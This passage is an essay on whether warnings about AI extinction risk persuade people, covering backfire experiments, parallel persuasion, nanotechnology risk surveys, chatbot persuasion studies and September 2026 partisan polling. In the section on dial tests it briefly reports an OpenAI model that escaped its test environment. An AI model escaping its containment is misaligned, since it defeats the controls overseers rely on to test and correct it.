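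Campaigners can still gain from talking to people whose views move less, but they waste their time on people who don't move and do harm by talking to people who move the wrong way. This last outcome is called backfire or backlash. Lazarsfeld's team had already noticed a few "boomerangs" among Ohio voters in 1940, who resented what they had read or heard.

Backfire is hard to rule out completely, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message. If sceptics' average estimate stays at 5%, half of them may have risen to 7% and the other half fallen to 3%. Guess and Coppock point out that if a group's average moves against the evidence, some members must have moved that way, but some may also have done so when the average moves with the evidence. They therefore also checked whether people's answers became more spread out after the evidence, as they would if some rose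 while others fell. In the death penalty experiment, the spread hardly changed.

### The search for backfire

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In June 2016, they showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans a chart from an invented study that linked stricter gun laws to either less gun crime or more. A control group saw no chart. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two short videos. Either both videos supported a higher minimum wage, both opposed it, one supported it and one opposed it, or both covered an unrelated point of wage law.

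The next table shows how much each side's average answer differed between the evidence most and least favourable to a policy. Each figure is the sum of the published effects of favourable and unfavourable evidence, adjusted for people's backgrounds. The first row uses the corrected numbers in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which lists eight small mistakes in the published paper that don't change its conclusions.

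| What people answered | Opponents of the policy | Supporters of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the death penalty (1–7) | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Belief that the death penalty cuts crime (1–7) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Support for a higher minimum wage (1–7) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Preferred minimum wage | $1.30 | $3.10 |
| Support for stricter gun laws | 5 points | 8 points |

Both sides moved with the evidence in every row. Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated, 23 pointed the same way as the evidence. Many of those estimates come from the same people answering two questions, so they aren't 24 independent tests, but any backfire would have to be rare or small to produce this result. A small backfire is still possible, because the estimated effect of each chart on opponents of gun control has a margin of error of about eight points.

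In the death penalty research, evidence about deterrence changed both sides' beliefs about crime equally but hardly changed opponents' support for the death penalty. Someone who thinks executions are wrong has no reason to change her mind on learning that they prevent murders. A person who thinks governments should never license software could likewise accept that AI is more dangerous than he thought and still oppose regulation as firmly as before.

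People who cared more about gun control changed their views less. In the researchers' appendix, the chart linking strict laws to more crime cut support for those laws by 18 points among people who placed the issue in the middle of the importance scale and by 2 points among those who placed it at the top. But having an extreme position made little difference on the minimum wage. People whose starting views were in the top or bottom quarter shifted their preferred wage by $2.25 between the two kinds of evidence, compared with $2.74 for everyone else. As with choosing what to read, whether people with firmer views respond differently depends on how researchers measure firmness.

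Opinions on gun control were the hardest to shift. Support for four specific gun policies, combined into an index, barely changed on either side. The survey ran about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, at the height of a national argument, and Guess and Coppock suggest that the timing explains why. An experiment on AI warnings in September 2026 would have had the same problem with timing.

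Factual corrections also seem to work on people who don't want to hear them. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,100 people and found no topic on which a correction made people more convinced of the false claim. An earlier study had found that effect among conservatives, who became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading that inspectors found none.

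Guess and Coppock cite one exception, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already averse to vaccination say they were less likely to get vaccinated. A second study found the same thing. Warnings that AI could cause extinction also leave readers more room to disagree than corrections do, because they are arguments about the future, while corrections concern something that has already happened.

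### Moving in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) later used a larger set of experiments to make the bolder claim that people on opposite sides respond to an argument in the same direction and by about the same amount. He charts each group as a line. The lines start at different heights because the groups disagree, but they have the same slope because the groups respond alike.

His example is an article in the *Wall Street Journal* by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, calling for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Researchers asked some people to read it and others to read nothing, then asked everyone about a flat tax on a seven-point scale. The participants were 860 people from an online work site and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists.

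| Effect of the article (1–7 scale) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

Democrats became more favourable to a Republican's tax plan, so there was no backfire. But "about the same amount" overstates how similar the parties' shifts were. Among the online workers, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, so the article left the parties further apart than before. The professionals moved about half as far as the online workers, as premise 5 would predict if professionals have firmer or better-informed views on tax.

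Coppock accepts that messages move some groups more than others, and he separates two versions of his claim. The strong version is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, which he says a single large experiment could easily refute. The weak version is that messages don't move anyone in the opposite direction to the one intended. He thinks the differences in effect size are rarely large enough to matter politically. A campaigner with a small budget might disagree, since a group that moves twice as far costs half as much to move by the same amount.

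The effects are small in any case. Coppock puts the usual shift at around five percentage points, and says a third to a half of it remains after ten days. If the same is true of AI, one good article would move Joan, the well-read sceptic, but only by a few points, and much of that would fade within ten days.

### New technologies

Many Americans had opinions about gun control and the death penalty long before researchers showed them any evidence. A technology that people have barely heard of is a closer comparison for AI risk.

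*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 American adults about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. More than half had heard nothing about it, and 28% had heard a little. About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new medical treatments, and one on possible harms, such as damage to the lungs and tiny devices for spying. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

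The researchers had also measured what they call cultural outlook. One scale ran from individualist to communitarian, and another from hierarchical to egalitarian. Individualists think that people should mostly look after themselves, and the researchers expected them to play down technological risks because taking those risks seriously can lead to limits on business. Communitarians put the group first and are more likely to see business as selfish.

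| Average answer (1 = risks greatly outweigh benefits, 4 = the reverse) | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |

Individualists became more favourable and communitarians less favourable, but the overall average didn't change, so a pollster who looked only at the average would have missed the effect. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians moved apart slightly more than individualists and communitarians as a whole.

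This doesn't contradict the finding that people follow evidence, because the message had two sides. Suppose the benefits paragraph raises individualists' answers by 0.3 and the risks paragraph lowers them by 0.2, while communitarians' answers rise by 0.2 and fall by 0.4. Both groups have moved in the direction each paragraph argued for, but individualists end up 0.1 higher and communitarians 0.2 lower. Giving the two paragraphs slightly different weights is enough to divide the groups. Balanced coverage of AI, with a worried expert and a calm one, could divide an audience this way even if neither expert's argument backfired.

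The division was small, about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers also compared many groups and used one-sided statistical tests, which are easier to pass. In those tests, the split between individualists and communitarians met the usual 5% threshold, but the split between hierarchical and egalitarian people didn't.

The result is still a problem for the claim about AI, which assumes that newcomers have no settled view to get in the way. Most of these people were new to nanotechnology, but they already had settled views on business and authority. Similarly, the forecasters who assumed that the world changes slowly already held that view when they met the arguments about AI.

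The nanotechnology survey also shows that comparing people who know a subject with people who don't can be misleading. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those who had already heard something about nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But those who had heard of it were also less worried about guns, nuclear power, mad cow disease and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology can't have calmed their fears of mad cow disease. People who are relaxed about risk are probably also keener to read about new technology. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* says that commentators who expected the public to warm to nanotechnology as it learned more had confused cause and effect. Surveys that find informed people either more or less worried about AI could be misread in the same way.

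People may need very little information to form a view that affects how they interpret what they read next. Druckman and Bolsen (2011), in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, studied opinions on genetically modified food and on carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology. They found that adding facts to an argument did little to strengthen it, and that people with clear initial opinions interpreted new facts to fit those opinions. So the first message that reaches Derek, the van driver, may affect how he reads the next one.

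*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read about fracking or carbon nanotubes. Scientific information raised support for these technologies, and politicised information about the science lowered it. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) found that warning people about such politicisation in advance reduced its effect and worked better than correcting it afterwards. Campaigners who expect critics to call the danger from AI a hoax might do well to warn people about that claim before they hear it.

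### Firm views and little knowledge

Joan's resistance seems reasonable because she has done the reading, but people can hold firm views without doing any. Fernbach and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, tested American adults on science and genetics and asked how well they understood genetically modified food. The more strongly people opposed the food, the lower they scored on the test and the higher they rated their own understanding. The results were similar in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

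Walter, who has read nothing about AI risk and is certain that it's nonsense, would fit this pattern. He might tell a pollster that he knows a good deal about AI, and so be classed as "familiar" with it, like Joan. If he then ignored a warning, the researcher would assume he was well informed and had weighed the case, though he had never heard it. This is a reason to test what people know rather than ask them, as the Harvard survey did.

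Fernbach and colleagues measured knowledge and opinion at the same time, so their study can't show whether teaching the strongest opponents some genetics would soften their views. It also can't show whether the overconfident, poorly informed people on AI would be those certain that it will kill everyone or those certain that it won't. The climate result suggests that the pattern may not appear with AI.

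### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can respond to a particular reader's reasons, while a written message that is the same for everyone may not address them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, asked almost 3,700 Americans for their views on immigration or on what schools should teach, then had an AI model argue for the other side. Some people read one general argument, some read an argument written to suit their background, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model.

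In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, Petrova (2026) reports that people moved an average of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the position they had initially opposed. The single general paragraph shifted views as much as the tailored paragraphs and the conversations did. This counts against premise 5, because these people held views on subjects that divide the country and the model was instructed to contradict them. The result is only modestly encouraging for campaigners, since the shifts are about the size that Coppock describes and the researchers measured them straight away.

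Velez and colleagues' chatbot moved people much further when it argued openly against their views on an economic policy. The questions differ, and people may also have had weaker views about that policy than about immigration.

None of these chatbots argued about the danger from AI. The closest evidence comes from the Harvard talk and the forecasters' eight-week debate. Both lacked control groups, and both showed little sign of backfire.

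Some of the AI Impacts participants who lowered their estimates after reading an argument for AI risk were probably just answering inconsistently, and others may have realised from the argument that their first guess was too high. To distinguish these cases from backfire, researchers would need a group that answered twice and read something irrelevant in between. They would also need to recruit enough sceptics to study separately, then show some a warning and others a rebuttal.

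### What people start with and what they see

If Coppock is right that everyone responds to arguments in much the same way, lasting disagreement needs another explanation. He suspects it comes mainly from signals about which groups hold which views and from differences in the arguments people hear.

Differences in exposure alone can drive people's estimates apart. For example, two neighbours might both put the danger from AI at 30%. If each warning they see raises their estimate by two points, each rebuttal lowers it by two, and the changes last, then a neighbour who sees eight warnings and two rebuttals over a year ends at 42%. The other, who sees two warnings and eight rebuttals, ends at 18%. Each may think the other is immune to reason, but both would return to 30% if they swapped news sources for a year.

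Real people respond less consistently than this. The Fox News viewers who switched to CNN changed some of their views, but the Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded posts didn't measurably change theirs. Responses also fade, so a difference in opinion would last only as long as people kept reading different things.

Parallel movement also seems to conflict with the Harvard results, where newcomers changed their views and people who knew the arguments well mostly didn't. The likely explanation is that the well-read people had already heard Soares's arguments, whereas Guess and Coppock invented their studies of gun laws and the death penalty, so even the most committed participants had never seen them. If that's right, new evidence could shift Joan's views about as much as other people's, though she would probably complain about its quality.

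Coppock's claim covers only facts and arguments. He excludes messages that tell people where their own side stands, because those can push opposing groups in opposite directions. When Americans hear that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less.

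## Whether party loyalty now shapes reactions to AI warnings

When a party leader takes a position on a new issue, many of the party's voters adopt it without hearing much of the argument. People rely on these signals, called elite cues, because they save work. Suppose Derek, the van driver, lives in Ohio and has always voted Republican. He has never worked out what he thinks about AI ending humanity, but he trusts President Trump on trade and immigration, so he goes along with him on AI too. This shortcut works only if the leader understands the issue.

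Derek's opinion on AI would then be hard to change even though he couldn't defend it for two minutes, because a warning that contradicts the president would have to overcome a loyalty he has held for decades. If a pollster asked him the same question three times over four years, as Converse's survey did, he would probably give the same answer each time and look like someone with a fixed opinion. The pollster would see otherwise only if the president changed his mind, because Derek would then change his too.

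Cues can also repel people. A Democrat who distrusts Trump may become more worried about AI on hearing him say it is safe.

Party loyalty can change how people judge the same facts. UMass Amherst's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 people in which Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on what corruption is, but judged identical behaviour by a president differently depending on their party. Most people know less about AI than about corruption, so they may need more guidance from a party.

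If party leaders take sides on AI warnings, timing matters a lot. People who belong to a party but are new to the issue might be open to a warning before then, and behave like people with settled views afterward.

### The leaders take sides

Party leaders spoke up within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The table lists the main events alongside the polls under way at the time.

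| September 2026 | Event | Polls under way |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 | Coxon warns that AI could cause human extinction | |
| Thursday 10 | Barack Obama urges Democrats to put AI at the centre of their agenda | |
| Friday 11 | Hillary Clinton calls AI "too dangerous" for partisan paralysis | |
| Weekend of 12–13 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slowdown; Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree | Politico (from the 13th) |
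| Monday 14 | Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax | Politico |
| Tuesday 15 | Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headline a forum on controlling AI | Politico (last day) |
| 16–21 | | CBS News (16–18), The Economist (18–21) |

Trump's posts tied AI warnings to party loyalties that were already strong. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. A Republican who had never thought about AI but was sure the Russia investigation was a fraud now had a ready-made opinion of the warnings.

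Other Republicans sent different signals. According to the Los Angeles Times, Senate Republican leader John Thune was working with Democrats on a law against AI's most catastrophic risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium but said the models had to be safe. Bannon, who shared the platform with Sanders, used to advise Trump. Loyal Republicans could therefore worry about AI and still agree with prominent figures on their own side.

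According to Basu, Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. On the left, Cervantes (2026) reported in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* that Sanders was promoting a plan in June to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. People who follow politics closely could have picked up their side's view months before 14 September, so comparing polls from before and after that date would miss part of the leaders' influence.

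### When the gap opened

The clearest sign of a political divide over extinction risk from AI comes from YouGov, which found almost no gap between liberals and conservatives in 2023 but a 17-point gap by September 2026. YouGov had published its figures by 15 September, so Trump's posts on 14 September are very unlikely to have caused the change.

Surveys with firm dates show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of Democrats and Republicans, including independents who lean towards each party, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

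| Year | Democrats | Republicans | President's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Democratic |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Democratic |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Democratic |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Democratic |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Republican |
| 2026 (June) | 56% | 49% | Republican |

Democrats had become more concerned than Republicans by June, three months before Coxon resigned. Since 2023, concern had risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hadn't changed significantly. That 18-point rise is close to the 19-point rise YouGov measured among liberals. The questions differ, but most of the movement on the left seems to have come before the September warnings.

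Views on jobs changed in the same way. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%.

Surveys from autumn 2025 found little political divide in concern about AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) was published in June but used interviews from the previous October. It found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. A Clearer Thinking survey from the same month as the interviews found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

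By December, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* was reporting that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, and by 13 points among liberals. Together, these surveys suggest that a gap in general worry opened gradually and became visible sometime between late 2025 and June 2026.

One explanation for this is that people are following a leader. Zaller's model predicts that the most politically attentive people will divide first because they hear the most cues, and people at the two ends of the spectrum tend to be attentive. Pew's finding that only the ends moved fits this prediction well.

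But the table also fits another explanation: people may fear a powerful technology less when their own side is in charge of it. In all six years, the party that didn't hold the White House was the more concerned one, though only by a point in 2025. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. A Democrat who had never heard what any politician thought of AI could still have become more worried once Trump controlled the agencies that use it. To separate the two explanations, pollsters would need a president whose party was warning about AI. If that party's voters then worried more than the opposition's, their party's warnings would be having a stronger effect than its control of the White House.

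People switching parties could also explain some of the change, but probably not much, because so few voters rank AI among their top issues.

### Why the polls disagree

In the same week of early 2026, two reputable polls found opposite gaps between the parties. The YouGov survey, which ended on 1 March, asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats were, compared with 37% of Republicans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, with interviews from 28 February to 2 March, asked whether people were concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans were among the most concerned, at 58%, compared with 52% of all voters and 63% of very conservative voters. If Republicans were about 45% of the sample, everyone else would have averaged about 47%.

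One sample was of adult citizens and the other of registered voters, but question wording seems the more likely cause of the difference. Losing control to a machine is partly a question of freedom and morals, and in the YouGov survey Republicans were more worried than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values (75% to 63%). Democrats were far more worried about its effect on the environment (75% to 39%), inequality (70% to 44%) and discrimination (70% to 44%). Answers to any broad question about what AI or technology might do to us will reflect these older differences between the parties.

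The results of the September polls conflict in much the same way. The Politico poll, which Blaze Media covered under a heading saying both sides "have the same fear", classified people by how they had voted in 2024. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews after Trump's posts, concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". People's expectations about jobs better predicted how pessimistic they were. Yet YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll for The Economist that began on the day the CBS interviews ended, found a wide gap between the parties over how serious the risks are. An Associated Press-NORC poll on the speed of AI development, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, also found a wide gap between the parties.

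The next table ranks the questions by the size of the gap between the parties. For comparison, it includes two questions from a May poll by Fox News (2026). In the Politico rows, left and right refer to how people voted in 2024.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
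| AI policy should put protecting the public first | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI development should pause | Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
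| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov for The Economist, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times on AP-NORC, September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

CBS and The Economist both used YouGov for their interviews, so method probably doesn't explain much of why their findings differ. The CBS summary covers a set of questions about harm, while The Economist's figure is for a single answer. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans think the risks are at least somewhat serious. An analyst could fairly say that views don't closely follow party. But if most of those Democrats choose "very serious" and most of those Republicans choose "somewhat serious", the same survey could also show a 24-point gap between the parties in the share choosing "very serious".

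The Economist's question also lets people decide which risks to consider. A Democrat may be thinking of electricity use and discrimination as well as extinction, and a Republican who mainly fears losing control of AI has fewer reasons to pick the strongest answer.

Questions about extinction itself produce smaller gaps, but some are still sizable. In the Politico poll, 43% on the left and 34% on the right thought AI posed a significant risk to humanity or would almost certainly destroy it. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found a wider gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. The results for Democrats are similar in the two polls, but those for Republicans differ by ten points, so a campaigner could accurately describe fear of extinction as either shared or divisive, depending on the poll.

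The gaps between the parties are mostly wider on questions about what to do. In the University of Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, which put several questions to the same people, Democrats and Republicans rated AI equally risky, but 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. The gap was only 4 points on industry funding, where the government isn't paying. Some of the difference has nothing to do with AI, because a Republican who dislikes federal programmes and international agreements in general doesn't need a cue from Trump to dislike them when they concern AI.

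The speed of development is different because neither party had an established position before 2026 on how fast AI companies should train their models. Trump has opposed a slowdown because it might hand the lead to China, and in the AP-NORC poll Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think competing with China was highly important. A leader's influence would be easiest to see on this issue, which is also where the gap between the parties is widest.

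### Where voters don't follow

Trump defended data centres in the same posts in which he dismissed the danger from AI, blaming a "sick conspiracy" against both. An Associated Press poll published two days later found that about 60% of respondents favoured limits on new data centres, regardless of party, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Most of the interviews must have taken place before the posts, so the poll doesn't measure their effect. But Trump had already backed the construction of data centres for a long time, and his voters seem not to have been persuaded.

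Another example is the proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which Trump supported. Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked voters about it three times in 2025 and found overwhelming opposition in both parties each time. People may live near a data centre or worry about their own children using chatbots, so they need less guidance from a leader on these issues than on the risk of extinction.

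Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by September, which also limits how much party cues can sway people. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. In an NBC News poll in March, 33% of voters said both parties were inadequate on AI policy, and another 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026).

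People show more party loyalty on AI when pollsters don't offer "neither" or "both" as answers. In April, 84% of Republicans told Fox News (2026) that their party would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, which offered both options, about half of Republicans chose their party. Many people seem to have a party they would back on AI if they had to choose, but not much confidence in it.

People who don't vote for a party may be the most uncertain. In the Politico poll, 16% on the right and 13% on the left didn't know whether AI development should pause, compared with 22% of the whole sample. If each side made up about 30% of the sample, about a third of everyone else didn't know. This could be because parties supply opinions to people who lack them, because people who don't vote pay less attention to the news, or both.

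### Britain

A country that heard the same warnings from different party leaders would help show how much of the gap is specific to American politics. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in Britain too, in the week of the September warnings. British people had no vote for or against Trump, so concern can grow after warnings without loyalty to him. But the voters of one party could still account for most of the national rise.

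The explanations for the American gap imply different patterns among British voters. If people mainly follow a leader, British opinion should divide wherever party leaders disagree about AI, and supporters of Reform UK, who tend to like Trump more than other British voters do, might be the least worried. If the left is more worried because it is keener to regulate business, Labour and Conservative voters should differ in much the same way as Democrats and Republicans. That explanation already has a problem in the United States. In 2023, conservatives there were slightly more worried than the left about AI ending humanity, even though the left was at least as keen to regulate business then as in 2026. If people fear AI more when their opponents are in government, supporters of Britain's opposition parties should be the most worried.

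British voters also hear American news, which makes the comparison less clear. Someone in Leeds who dislikes Trump could have become more worried about AI after reading his posts.

### Who delivers the warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the research firm ran before the September news, which give some idea of how messengers matter. In the first, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited the worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason for people to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

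Party loyalty may not explain this, because Musk had worked in Trump's administration in 2025 and didn't win the conservatives over either. They may have suspected that AI companies call for a slowdown to protect themselves from lawsuits, a view Sacks later expressed in public. That suspicion could lead them to reject a messenger from either party.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The dangers they had dismissed as scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible, and the conservatives grudgingly accepted that government should regulate AI. They still preferred specific measures, such as a way to switch systems off in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general.

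This resembles what the sceptical forecasters said in 2023, that a demonstration would shift their views and further argument wouldn't. But the comparison between rounds is weak evidence, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people stupid, added the claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. No group heard the new script with the executives left in, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants.

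In the first round, participants also supported all six policies on offer, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. A conservative who thinks the executives are scaremongering may therefore still back the rules those executives ask for, and a campaign for those rules may not have to convince people of the extinction risk first.

In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, so a conversation that would otherwise have moved their views by 10 points would move them by about 7.

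Trump's claim that Democrats were stoking the panic labels AI warnings in the same way. If the result carries over, a warning would keep most of its effect on a Republican who had heard that claim. That would count against the idea that loyalty alone decides how people react, and it would fit the evidence that opposing sides tend to move in the same direction when they read the same argument. Outside a study, though, a person who hears that a source is hostile can stop listening, and the loss of effect would then be closer to 100%.

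### Following a leader or avoiding the news

Polls broken down by party can't show whether Republicans heard the warnings and rejected them or never heard them properly. In a hypothetical group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 40 people in each party are already worried. A new warning worries a third of the unworried people who hear it and take it seriously. All the Democrats hear it and take it seriously, so 20 of their 60 unworried members become worried, bringing the Democratic total to 60.

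| | Republicans follow their leader | Republicans avoid the news |
|---|---|---|
| Unworried before the warning | 60 | 60 |
| Hear the warning | 60 | 15 |
| Take it seriously | 15 | 15 |
| Become worried | 5 | 5 |
| Worried afterwards | 45 | 45 |

A gap in worry between the parties, for example 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, could arise because Republicans are following Trump or because they are avoiding the news. If they are following Trump, a campaign needs a messenger they trust as much as him. If they are avoiding the news, it needs to get its existing messengers onto the programmes Republicans watch.

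Asking people whether they have heard the warning would help tell the two cases apart, since all of the unworried Republicans would say yes in the first and only a quarter in the second. In practice the cases overlap. Trump couldn't call the danger a hoax without mentioning it, so some Republicans who avoid the mainstream news will have heard about it from him, along with the reason to ignore it. Someone who believes him is then less likely to open the next article about AI. A survey in October would record that this person hadn't read much about AI, but not that believing Trump had led them to avoid the news.

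The Politico poll offers a possible test, because its interviews began the day before Trump's posts and ended the day after. If the interviews were spread about evenly across the days, roughly 200 people on the right answered on the Sunday and another 200 on the Tuesday. With groups that small, a difference of less than about ten points between the two days could easily be chance. People who answer surveys on a Sunday may also differ from those who answer on a Tuesday.

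Repeating an earlier survey would be more informative. A third round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's questions about AI, which it breaks down by party, would show how far each party had moved since the summer. Surveying the same people again would be even better, because Annenberg could then check whether the Republicans who changed their minds were the ones who had heard Trump's view.

Only an experiment can hold exposure constant. Researchers could give everyone the same warning and tell a random half where Trump stands. If the Republicans who heard his position were less worried than those who didn't, they would be following him, since everyone saw the warning. But most Republicans who follow politics already know his position, so the reminder might have no effect, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that his views don't matter. Experiments on the warnings themselves have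 the same pretreatment problem.

Researchers could test the effect of party loyalty with a bill that few people have heard of. One bill before Congress in September would put independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for emergencies. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, so researchers could truthfully describe it to some people as Trahan's bill, to others as Obernolte's, and to the rest without naming a sponsor. If Republicans liked it better as Obernolte's, the difference would be the effect of naming a sponsor from their own party. If they liked it about as well under either name, party loyalty would matter less to opinion on AI than the September polls suggest.
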